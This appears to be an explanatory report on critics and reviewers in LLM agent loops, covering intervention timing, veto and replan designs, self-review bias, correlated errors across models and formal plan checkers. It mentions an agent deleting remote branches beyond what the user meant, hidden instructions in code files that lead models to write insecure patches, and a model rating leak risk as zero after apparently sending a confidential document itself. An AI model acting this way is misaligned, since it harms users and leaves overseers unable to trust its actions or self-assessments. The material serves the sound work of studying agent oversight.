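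Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

Length is only part of the reason. Long projects also tend to be vaguer than short ones, with more room to choose a bad direction and fewer results that would expose the mistake, so an agent's record on them reflects both problems. Vagueness can make even a short task hard, such as scoring a philosophical argument. Software work provides frequent corrections, since a controller can learn from a failing test within seconds that an edit was wrong. A poor research question is harder to notice because the experiments it leads to can all run without an error.

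### Limits of the model and limits of the design

One way to tell these apart is to keep the model fixed and change the system around it. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer once the harness hid its older answers. In the planning experiments by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol almost never sent back an impossible sub-goal until it had the relevant facts about the scene. In both cases the model had an ability that it didn't show under the original design. The ledger agent also did better when a fresh copy took over every five transactions, although passing work between copies has drawbacks.

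Other limits depend on the model, even when the design stays the same. Sinha and colleagues tested how many additions a model could carry out in a single reply while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried couldn't get past six. The weak results on philosophical arguments probably also depend on the model. It can read a whole argument at once, so a long history or a missing tool is unlikely to explain why it scores arguments less well than a person does.

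Even with a better model, a single controller still works from one history and decides alone when the work is finished. If it wrongly decides at step 4 that the time zone is causing a problem, it reads that conclusion at every later step and is likely to drop it only after a contrary result or a correction from another reader. Greater accuracy makes such mistakes rarer, but it also encourages people to assign longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99.99% of the time and cannot repair its errors would complete 99% of 100-step tasks but only 37% of 10,000-step tasks.

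## At which points can a critic check a decision, and what can it do about it?

A developer adding a critic to an agent must choose when it checks the controller's work, what it reads, and what it can do if it finds a problem. These choices are independent, so a critic that reads the whole trajectory might be limited to giving advice, while a simple rule that reads one command might be able to block it.

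### When the critic looks

A critic can check the plan, an action before it runs, the result of an action, or the finished work. The table shows these four checks for the branch incident, supposing that the controller wrote a plan first.

| Point | What the critic sees | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| On the plan | The request, and a plan to list the branches, pick out the old ones and delete them | It can ask which branches count, but can't see which ones the pattern will match |
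| Before the delete | The request and the exact command, which names remote branches | It can stop the deletion before anything is lost |
| After the delete | The command and the server's confirmation | It can stop further deletions and ask for a repair, which works only if a copy survives |
| On the finished work | The message "I removed the old branches", and whatever else the harness passes on | It can have the report corrected, but the message alone gives no sign of a problem |

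Mistakes in a plan are the easiest to correct because the agent hasn't acted yet. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), one model judged lists of household actions and another revised them. The lists recorded what people had done in a simulated home, not plans a model had written. The judges caught a microwave being turned off before it was on, and a sandwich task that stopped after the bread was sliced. They missed some inefficiencies, such as picking up an object long before using it, and objected to some necessary steps, such as picking up a plate a second time for another use. They also couldn't see the room, so they couldn't have known whether the plate was there.

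A critic that checks an action just before it runs can prevent harm, but it has to predict the result. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained small models to do this for coding agents. During training, a larger teacher model had access to what followed each recorded action, and the small model learned to match the teacher's judgements without that information. In one task, the agent tried to suppress a false warning with an edit that still let the program reach the old warning code. The critic blocked the edit and prompted the agent for a more focused one. The agent inspected the code again and moved the check to the right place, and the tests passed. Without the critic, the agent had failed this task.

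After an action, the critic can read the actual result, but it may be too late to help. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover from around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. A critic that waited for an error message would have intervened too late in many of these runs.

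Only a critic that runs after the agent finishes can compare everything the agent did with everything the user asked for. It can notice a missing file or a false claim, but it runs too late to prevent damage from earlier actions.

Some designs check less often than every step. One existing method gives a coding agent feedback every five steps. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 50 tasks, using the same small model as for their own critic, and judged 3 of its 284 interventions beneficial. Their own critic intervened 242 times, and 109 of those interventions were beneficial and 27 harmful. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because they had also trained their critic for this kind of work.

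The controller can also choose when to call a critic. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) gave it a tool for this. This avoids the badly timed interruptions of a fixed or random schedule, but a controller that hasn't detected a possible mistake has no reason to call the critic, and the controller in the branch incident probably wouldn't have called it.

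Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, found that one of their agents, Gemma-4-31B, stated complete confidence at 86% of its steps. To find the best moment to intervene, they took 1,864 recorded runs, tried a correction after every step except the last, and let the agent finish each time. In Gemma's failed but recoverable runs on a set of simulated apps, corrections helped most in the middle of the run. The first clear mistake came in the last third, when perhaps too little of the run remained for a correction to help as much. A critic therefore needs more than the location of the mistake to choose when to intervene.

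### What the critic can do

A critic has the least power when it can only give advice. In the design by Polezhaev and colleagues, the critic's analysis and suggestions are returned as tool output, which the controller can ignore. Afoud and Wu (2026) argue in *VReAct* that verdicts should be binding and enforced by ordinary program code. A binding verdict prevents the controller from ignoring a valid objection, but it also prevents a correct controller from overriding a mistaken critic.

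A veto stops an action before it runs, and the controller must find another. If the harness can restore the environment, a critic can also have an action undone after it runs. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a critic that predicts whether a run will fail. If the predicted risk is above 60%, the harness undoes the latest action and the agent tries again. Undoing an action works in a simulated home, but a deletion on a shared server may be permanent.

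A critic can also replace the action. In one of the four methods that Li, Duan and colleagues compared, a stronger model writes the next action and the agent carries it out. This leaves no objection for the controller to misunderstand, but the stronger model is doing the controller's job for that step. On the simulated apps, using any of the four methods at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that loss is chance, since an agent that repeats the rest of a successful run will sometimes fail even without a critic stepping in.

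If the agent makes several complete attempts, the critic can choose among them without interrupting any. Vasudev and colleagues estimated how much a perfect critic could improve results on HotpotQA questions. Undoing actions only in runs that were going to fail would add 4.0 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the agent, and picking the better of two finished runs would add 6.7 to 11.0. Choosing works for answers, or for code written in separate copies of a project, but not for deleting branches from a shared server, because the first attempt already takes effect.

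A critic that can send work back can do more than veto, because it can reject a whole plan or result. Afoud and Wu assign a separate checker to each level of the work, so a rejection also shows which part to redo. They haven't yet built the checker that would test whether the results of different steps fit together.

Finally, a critic can call in a human. Zhao and colleagues' critic pauses the agent when progress requires information, permission or access that only a person can give. In the branch incident, only this could have settled what the user meant, because a stronger model's replacement action would still have been a guess.

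### What the critic reads

A critic that reads only the action can detect a command that is dangerous in any context. Like a fixed rule, though, it can't determine whether the user asked for that command. When Anthropic tried an approval reviewer that read only tool calls, the reviewer blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The whole trajectory contains the request and the evidence so far, but it can be too long for the critic. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, the input exceeded their small critic's limit in 906 of 1,869 calls, and the software cut off the beginning. The trajectory also gives the critic no facts that the controller lacks. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a reviewer for customer-service agents that has exactly the information the agent has when it acts. This reviewer can catch a policy breach that the agent overlooked, but not an error caused by a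 fact that neither has. It also only records verdicts on completed steps, so it would count as a critic here only if the controller read those verdicts during the run.

The controller's reasoning can reveal a false assumption, such as that all the old branches belong to the user. But it can also lead the critic to judge a bad action safe, so Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from its reviewer's input.

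A critic with access to the environment can check such a belief itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a kind of judge that bases its verdict on explicit checks, such as reading a file or querying the state of the environment. A critic can also run a project's tests. One critic in the experiments by Li, Duan and colleagues works in a copy of the environment restored to the step under review, so its checks don't affect the original. In the branch incident, a critic like this could look up who last worked on each branch, but it couldn't look up what the user meant by "old".

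### Pass, Refine or Replan in a household robot

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HoloMind, an agent that runs a simulated household robot. Each task has nine goals on average, such as bringing a cup of coffee to a desk, and usually takes agents more than 2,000 steps. HoloMind divides the controller's work among modules run by models that read both text and images. A high-level planner splits the task into goals, a low-level planner turns each goal into sub-goals, and an executor turns those into movements.

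At every step, a critic reads the robot's observations and the state of the other modules. It then issues one of three directives, with a written explanation of the problem or a suggested alternative:

- **Pass:** the robot carries on as planned.
- **Refine:** the current module adjusts its own work, for instance by changing the robot's viewpoint.
- **Replan:** the problem goes back to an earlier module, which makes a new plan.

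Suppose the robot has to pick up an apple from a table but can't see the apple. The critic first has the executor turn the robot. If the apple still doesn't appear, the critic passes the problem up to the high-level planner, which reconsiders the task. In another case, the robot failed to slice some bread. The critic worked out that the bread wasn't resting on a surface, proposed a correction and stored the lesson for later.

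The critic can't always recover from a mistake it initially missed. In one run, the robot put a book in the wrong place and HoloMind didn't detect it. The problem became apparent only when the robot tried to pick up a second book. The critic couldn't repair it and returned control to the planner, and the task ended.

Zhu and colleagues measured the critic's effect by removing it from a version that used Qwen3-VL-32B throughout. The share of objects that ended up in the required state fell from 51.2% to 29.2%, and the share of tasks completed in full fell from 15.0% to 6.5%. Manipulation steps per task rose from 28.7 to 222, which suggests the robot kept repeating failed actions. Removing the high-level planner or the long-term memory reduced performance less.

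These figures probably overstate what a critic would add to an ordinary agent loop. HoloMind relies on its critic to send failures back to the planners, so removing the critic also removes that feedback. In a ReAct loop, the controller receives this feedback directly. A better critic also helped less than a better planner. When every module used a smaller 8B model, upgrading only the critic to the 32B model raised the share of objects in the right state from 24.5% to 28.5%, while upgrading only the low-level planner raised it to 42.8%.

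### A critic that asks the controller to continue

The goal-completion critic built by Lima and colleagues acts when the controller stops. The critic, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the user's goal and the log of reasoning, actions and results, but it has no tools, so it can't inspect the scene. The controller, OpenAI's o3, receives spoken instructions after a small model has separated them from conversation. It can request one robot action at a time, query the latest description of the scene, and check for events such as an emergency stop.

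The critic has to prompt o3 to continue when it has only talked about a feasible task, but let it stop when the goal is impossible, the robot has failed repeatedly, or the next action needs the user's consent. In those cases, the system should report the failure and its cause. For example, when a user told one robot to fly to Paris, the controller correctly explained that it couldn't. A critic that objected to every run without an action would have sent it back to try.

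A critic that checks a decision only after the action can't prevent an unsafe movement. When a user asked a robot for a tool to screw with, it chose a small screwdriver and planned a motion that would have hit the table, so the user pressed the emergency stop. Preventing the collision without human intervention would have required a check before the robot moved.

Lima and colleagues didn't measure the critic's effect. Their experiments were demonstrations that didn't compare runs with and without the critic. They also don't show how often it recognised a run that consisted only of talk, or how often it wrongly prolonged a run.

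### What happens after an objection

An objection usually can't change the controller's next choice unless the reason for it is added to the controller's context. In Claude Code, the controller receives the refusal, the reason, and an instruction to find a safer path and not work around the block. The plan judge in the study by Hariharan and colleagues lists each faulty step's position, the type of correction and the reason.

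Giving the agent a more detailed reason can help or hurt. Vasudev and colleagues replaced a generic warning with a specific explanation written by the agent's own model. Success on HotpotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1. Both agents did better with no critic, scoring 57.0% and 64.0% respectively.

One objection can also lead to others. Vasudev and colleagues found that nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. After one action was undone, the agent would often abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered further objections until it reached its limit of three. They recommend against intervening in the first two steps, which is reasonable for answering questions, but a critic meant to prevent deletions must check every step.

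Developers cap the number of objections so that controller and critic don't argue indefinitely.

| Critic | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plan judge (Hariharan and colleagues) | 5 rounds | The latest plan stands, even if objections remain |
| Failure predictor (Vasudev and colleagues) | 3 interventions per run | The agent carries on without further interventions |
| Approval reviewer (Anthropic) | 3 denials in a row, or 20 in total | The harness stops the model and asks the user, or ends the run if it can't ask |
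| Checkers at each level (Afoud and Wu) | A fixed number of rejections per level | The agent declines to answer and names the level that failed |
| HoloMind's critic (Zhu and colleagues) | No separate limit described, only 16,000 steps per task | The task ends |

Letting the latest version stand is acceptable when the remaining fault is a wasted movement, but not when it is an irreversible deletion. If the controller in the branch incident responded to a denial by trying to delete the branches one at a time, the third denial in a row would bring in the user, who could explain the request. The limit on total denials covers an agent that mixes blocked actions with harmless ones without reaching three denials in a row.

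Afoud and Wu tested the effect of letting an agent decline to answer. Without checks, their agents answered none of ten questions, and every run continued until it hit a limit on steps or tokens. With checks and no separate planner, the agent answered eight of ten and declined the other two. But the pilot had only 47 runs on five distinct questions, and they didn't separate the effect of the checks from that of other controls on the loop.

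The right number of rounds depends on the task. In the household plans, 62% of the lists needed no more changes after one round and 96.5% after three. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) reports steadier gains, with average success rising from 81.7% to 85.2% after one round, 88.3% after two and 90.8% after three. A plan can still be wrong when the critic stops objecting. As the judge, DeepSeek-R1 failed to flag between 32% and 38% of the errors in the household plans, even after repeated rounds.

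## Can a model catch its own mistakes, or must the critic be a different model?

More rounds of review don't help if the critic can't recognise the error. This is a particular risk when the controller reviews its own work, because whatever caused the mistake can also lead the same model to approve it. Using a second model as the critic reduces these shared failures only if the two models tend to make different mistakes.

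### Checking can be easier than solving

The argument for self-review is that checking an answer can take less work than producing it. A Sudoku puzzle may need a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. But a model that doesn't know the answer to a factual question usually can't tell whether a proposed answer is right. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and found that review helped more with logic puzzles and mathematics than with general or specialist knowledge.

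They measured a critic's benefit by imagining a controller that keeps trying until the critic accepts an answer. The critic's gain is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose the controller is right 60% of the time, and the critic accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 percentage points. A critic that accepts every answer has a gain of zero, even though its verdicts are 90% accurate when the controller is right 90% of the time.

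The case against self-review is that a model has the same blind spots when it checks a decision as when it made it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models' answers through written feedback, notes that a model's own feedback can't identify information the model lacks. A different model wouldn't help either if only the user has that information, as in the branch incident.

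### The early results

Two methods made self-review popular in 2023. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model criticises a failed attempt and then tries again. Both papers reported gains. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to repair their reasoning without an informative external signal, according to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026).

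These results conflict less than they seem to. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) describes Reflexion as retrying using feedback signals, so the model learns from outside that its attempt failed. A controller reviewing its own work mid-task usually has no such signal, so it must first work out whether anything is wrong.

### Reasoning models check as they write

Models trained to reason before answering are much better at correcting themselves, at least while they are still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests for a blind spot in which a model corrects an error in someone else's text but leaves the same error in its own. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5% with reasoning switched off and 89.4% with it on. Appending the word "Wait" to the model's output with reasoning off raised its score to 79.3%, so it could already correct many of these errors but rarely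 started to.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers planted errors in the reasoning of several models. Every model recovered from some of the errors, but all except DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

A separate review after the answer is finished adds much less. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained almost nothing from reviewing their own finished answers. They suggest that these models already check their work while writing the solution, which leaves little for another review to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

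In both Qwen families, reasoning training lowered the false-alarm rate in self-review but raised the miss rate, so the trained models accepted their own wrong answers more often. The same training made them better critics of other model families. The models were all open ones from 2025 or earlier, and the problems were short, so the results may not fully apply to current agents on long tasks.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

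A harness can have a model review its own work in the same conversation or in a fresh context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this choice matters a great deal.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software faults and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' tests then showed which patches worked. When a model rated patches in a fresh context, it gave a working patch a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the model rated its patch in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Without a fresh context, ratings rose more for faulty patches, which a critic needs to catch, than for working ones.

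The researchers also hid instructions in code files that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed its own work in the same conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after it had apparently sent the document itself.

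The bias toward its own patches appeared when the conversation implied that the model had written the patch. Telling the model "you wrote this" in a fresh context made little difference. The bias was much weaker when another model had written the patch, and allowing more reasoning didn't consistently reduce it. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of other people's code could therefore overestimate how well the agent will judge its own.

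These experiments used single actions and simple prompts, and Khullar and colleagues didn't test long agent runs. But sending the work to a fresh context for review is simple enough to adopt anyway, even if the same model does the review. This costs more because it gives up the savings from caching. It also doesn't remove any blind spots that come from the model's training.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

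Models also tend to favour their own answers over others, a bias called self-preference. Khullar and colleagues cite evidence that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is predictable to that model. The preference isn't always a fault, since a strong model's answers may be better.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other families. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

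Any measure of how similar two models' mistakes are must correct for chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel and colleagues counted only agreement beyond what chance predicts. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend among 349 models.

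When different models miss the same question, they often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is especially bad for review, because the critic is then checking the same answer it would have given.

Using a critic from another company reduces the overlap in errors only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a mix of easier tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. All 67 models in a larger group failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. These figures don't directly measure how often a critic misses errors, because a model may notice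 a flaw in a solution to a problem it can't solve.

Adding more critics runs into the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

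independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why low correlation isn't enough. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the share of false claims that both accept is

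$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

They found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table combines those correlations with invented error rates, for a controller that accepts 20% of false claims.

| Critic | False claims the critic accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
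| Another family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
| Another family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% |

A more accurate critic from the same family does as well here as an equally accurate one from another family, and a less accurate critic from another family does worse than either. In the actual measurements, changing families lowered joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Gorbett and colleagues took these figures from probes, which read a model's judgement from its internal activity, so critics that write out their verdicts may behave differently.

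Lu and colleagues found more support for outside critics. In their tests, review by a model from another family worked better than self-review, and the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. Some of the gain may come from how the models were paired, because a strong model that reviews all the other families will often be reviewing weaker models, which leave more errors to find.

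### Reviewers from another company

Several products now pair models from different companies. In April 2026, GitHub introduced Rubber Duck, a critic for its coding agent Copilot CLI. When Claude is the controller, a GPT model reviews its work after it drafts a plan, writes complicated code, or writes tests it has not yet run. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* says the critic looks for blind spots, design flaws and other substantive problems. GitHub expects plan reviews to help most, since later work builds on the plan. In one case, the critic found that a proposed job scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

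On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that span at least three files and would normally take over 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse arrangement, with Claude reviewing GPT.

Microsoft's research agent, Researcher, uses a second company's model to review the draft report, but not the plan. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains that GPT writes the report and Claude reviews it. Claude also produces the improved version, so it does part of the writing as well as the judging. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), compares this system with the single-model version on 100 research tasks. The two-model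 system scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy.

Neither company compared its critic with a fresh copy of the first model doing the same review, so the gains show that a second review helped, but not that the reviewer had to be another company's model. In GitHub's test, GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was better at these tasks than Sonnet, rather than because it was different.

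*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes a developer's log in which a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The same doubt applies here, because a fresh copy of Claude might have found some of those bugs too. paddo wrote the post in response to Anthropic's own review process for Claude Code, in which every model reviewer is Claude. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes Anthropic merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by over 40%. The process also includes required tests and a separate security review, so the improvement can't be attributed to same-model review alone.

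### What shared failure costs over a long run

Anchan and Sen give a simple way to calculate the effect of shared failure. Let $q$ be the critic's recall, the share of failed steps it would catch if it never shared the controller's failures. Let $\rho$ be the chance that it does share the cause of a given failure, in which case it misses it. Its effective recall is then

$$q_{\text{eff}} = q(1-\rho).$$

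Now suppose a step fails with probability $e$, and the controller gets one retry whenever the critic catches a failure. The step ends in failure if the critic misses the error, or if it catches the error and the retry fails too. With $e_r$ as the retry's own failure rate, the chance of this is

$$e(1-q_{\text{eff}}) + e\,q_{\text{eff}}\,e_r.$$

Suppose a controller fails on 5% of steps, retries also fail 5% of the time, and a critic has a recall of 80% on failures it doesn't share with the controller. If it shares none, it misses failures on 1% of all steps and failed retries add another 0.2%, so 1.2% of steps still fail. If it shares half, its effective recall is 40% and 3.1% of steps still fail.

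| Chance of shared failure, $\rho$ | Effective recall | Failure per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.2% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 2.15% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 3.1% | 21% |
| 1, or no critic | 0% | 5% | 8% |

Even the critic that shares half of the controller's failures raises the success rate from 8% to 21%. But a developer who tested the critic only on errors it doesn't share would expect the rate to reach 55%.

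The studies of correlated errors can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because it is a probability and not a correlation coefficient. Anchan and Sen suppose that $\rho$ is lower for a critic in a fresh context than for a self-check in the same conversation, but they call this plausible, not established. The results from Khullar and colleagues are consistent with this. A direct test would have the same critic check the same work on a long task, once in a fresh context and once in the original conversation.

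### Failed retries and false alarms

The example assumes that a retry is as reliable as a first attempt, which is probably optimistic because the steps that need a retry are harder than average. Suppose one step in ten is hard and fails 41% of the time, while the rest fail 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is still 5%, but 82% of the failures are on hard steps, so a retry fails about 34% of the time. With no shared failure, success over 50 steps then drops from 55% to 30%.

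If the failed attempt stays in the context, it can also make further errors more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found with models that weren't reasoning. And the controller may not make good use of the objection. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models struggle to incorporate feedback fully, even though its experiments included feedback written with access to the correct answer. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) found that reasoning models often ignored correct solutions that researchers gave them.

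Anchan and Sen's formula also assumes that the critic never spoils a good step. A real critic sometimes objects to one, and the controller may then replace it with a bad one. If the false-alarm rate is $f$ and the controller redoes every step the critic objects to, this adds $(1-e)\,f\,e_r$ to the failure rate. When retries are as reliable as first attempts, so that $e_r = e$, the total simplifies to

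$$e\,[1 - (1-e)(q_{\text{eff}} - f)].$$

The critic therefore improves reliability only if its effective recall is higher than its false-alarm rate. A false-alarm rate of 10% lowers success over 50 steps from 55% to 43% when the critic shares none of the controller's failures, and from 21% to 16% when it shares half of them. Even with no shared failures, the critic would object to about five good steps and only two bad ones, because good steps are much more common.

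## How much better is a critic that can run tests, use tools or apply formal rules?

When the billing agent changed 30 days to 31, five tests failed. Those tests compare dates, so the controller's confidence in its diagnosis could not affect the results. A critic that is itself a model might have accepted the same wrong diagnosis.

### What a program check can and can't settle

A program check computes its verdict from the work, not from the controller's explanation. In Anchan and Sen's formula, $q_{\text{eff}} = q(1-\rho)$, the chance of shared failure $\rho$ is therefore zero for any error the check covers. The check misses all other errors, so its recall $q$ for them is zero.

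What tests can catch depends on what someone has written down as correct. The 40 tests would have passed if the controller had rewritten the expected dates, because the specification would then have been wrong. They also passed after an edit that might have changed the sales report, because no test covered the report. A test can check that an invoice shows the total, but not whether the invoice looks professional.

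A critic that runs tests can still share the controller's mistake if the controller wrote the tests. Suppose the controller wrongly believes that due dates follow UTC, and writes both the code and a new test. The test will run correctly and the code will pass, because both use the UTC date. Tests that existed before the run, like the shop's original 40, don't have this weakness.

### Proposing plans until a checker accepts one

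In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues propose a design in which a model only suggests plans and outside checkers decide whether they are valid. One of their examples is Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time. A description in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, gives each action's preconditions and effects. Picking up a block, for instance, requires an empty hand and nothing on top of the block. Given this description, a program called VAL can step through any plan and report the first action whose preconditions don't hold.

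The LLM-Modulo loop works as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Translators, which can also be models, put the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. The critics examine it. "Hard" critics check correctness, such as preconditions, timing or a budget. "Soft" critics judge style or the user's preferences, and can be models.
4. The harness combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
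5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan, or when the rounds run out.

A critic's feedback can be just "try again", one error, a list of all the errors, or a suggested replacement for part of the plan. People take part only before the loop starts. An expert approves the formal description once per domain, and the user fills gaps in each request. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the loop partly because a person who keeps prompting until the plan is right may be supplying the answer. This is known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

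Any plan that passes VAL is correct according to the formal description. If the description omits that two blocks are glued together, VAL will accept a plan that separates them. The model also still has to propose the plans, and it may never propose one that passes.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with VAL's feedback, the model solved 82% of Blocks World problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of problems in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes move packages. It solved only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with obfuscated names. VAL is just as reliable there, but the model rarely produced a plausible plan for it to check.

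The figures also suggest that more rounds have limited value. Without a checker, GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 Blocks World problems. If every attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve 99.8%. The 82% may come from a different set of problems, but the gap between 82% and 99.8% is wide enough to suggest that the model kept failing on the same problems.

On a travel-planning test, researchers turned the requirements into critics, including the traveller's budget and a rule that attractions should be varied. Within ten rounds, the success rate rose sixfold, but only to about 4%, because the best earlier method with GPT-3.5-Turbo had succeeded 0.7% of the time. Models wrote working code for the hard critics and, with light supervision, listed which kinds of critic the task needed. This saves labour, but a model's misunderstanding could also enter the specification.

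The paper's claim that language models can't plan has held up less well than its design. The claim rests on models from 2024 and earlier, and later reasoning models plan much better. A better planner should need fewer rounds, but its plans can go through the same checks. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planning program can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. Their design is more useful when a developer can write checks for parts of a problem but has no program that solves the whole.

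### When the model judges the plan instead

The same researchers tried using GPT-4 as the checker in graph colouring, where the task is to colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. GPT-4 was no better at recognising a valid colouring than at producing one. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers gave worse results than a single attempt, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

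Kambhampati and colleagues argue that checking is no easier than solving for a model that retrieves roughly familiar text instead of reasoning through the problem. That claim looks too strong for newer models. Lu and colleagues found that review helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics, where checking ought to be easier than solving.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* puts a model critic inside an agent loop. Its 50 tasks include Blocks World, Logistics and two new domains, one about assigning traffic to servers and the other about assigning patients to hospital beds. The agent reads each task in ordinary English, while a PDDL description it can't see determines whether each action is allowed. The run ends if the agent takes an action whose preconditions don't hold.

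The critic is a separate call to the controller's own model. It reads the same history and approves or rejects each proposed action and each claim that the task is finished. A rejection goes back to the controller with a reason and uses up one of a limited number of calls. The table compares this setup with ReAct alone, across four models.

| | ReAct | ReAct with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks completed | 23% | 19% |
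| Solvable tasks ended by a forbidden action | 67% | 66% |
| Solvable tasks that ran out of calls | 0.6% | 15% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Average tokens per task | 25,600 | 45,100 |

Since the critic reviewed every action, it must have approved the forbidden one in about two thirds of the runs on solvable tasks. Its rejections mostly added delay. The drop in completed tasks is too small to distinguish from chance, so the study supports the claim that self-critique doesn't help with plans, but not that it makes them worse. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, chosen because they don't reason at length before answering. A reasoning model might be a better critic.

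Missing information explains part of the result. The controller could check the current state of the puzzle at any time, but it did so before only about 7% of its actions. The critic had no tools, so when the controller hadn't checked, the critic had to rely on the same unverified beliefs about the puzzle.

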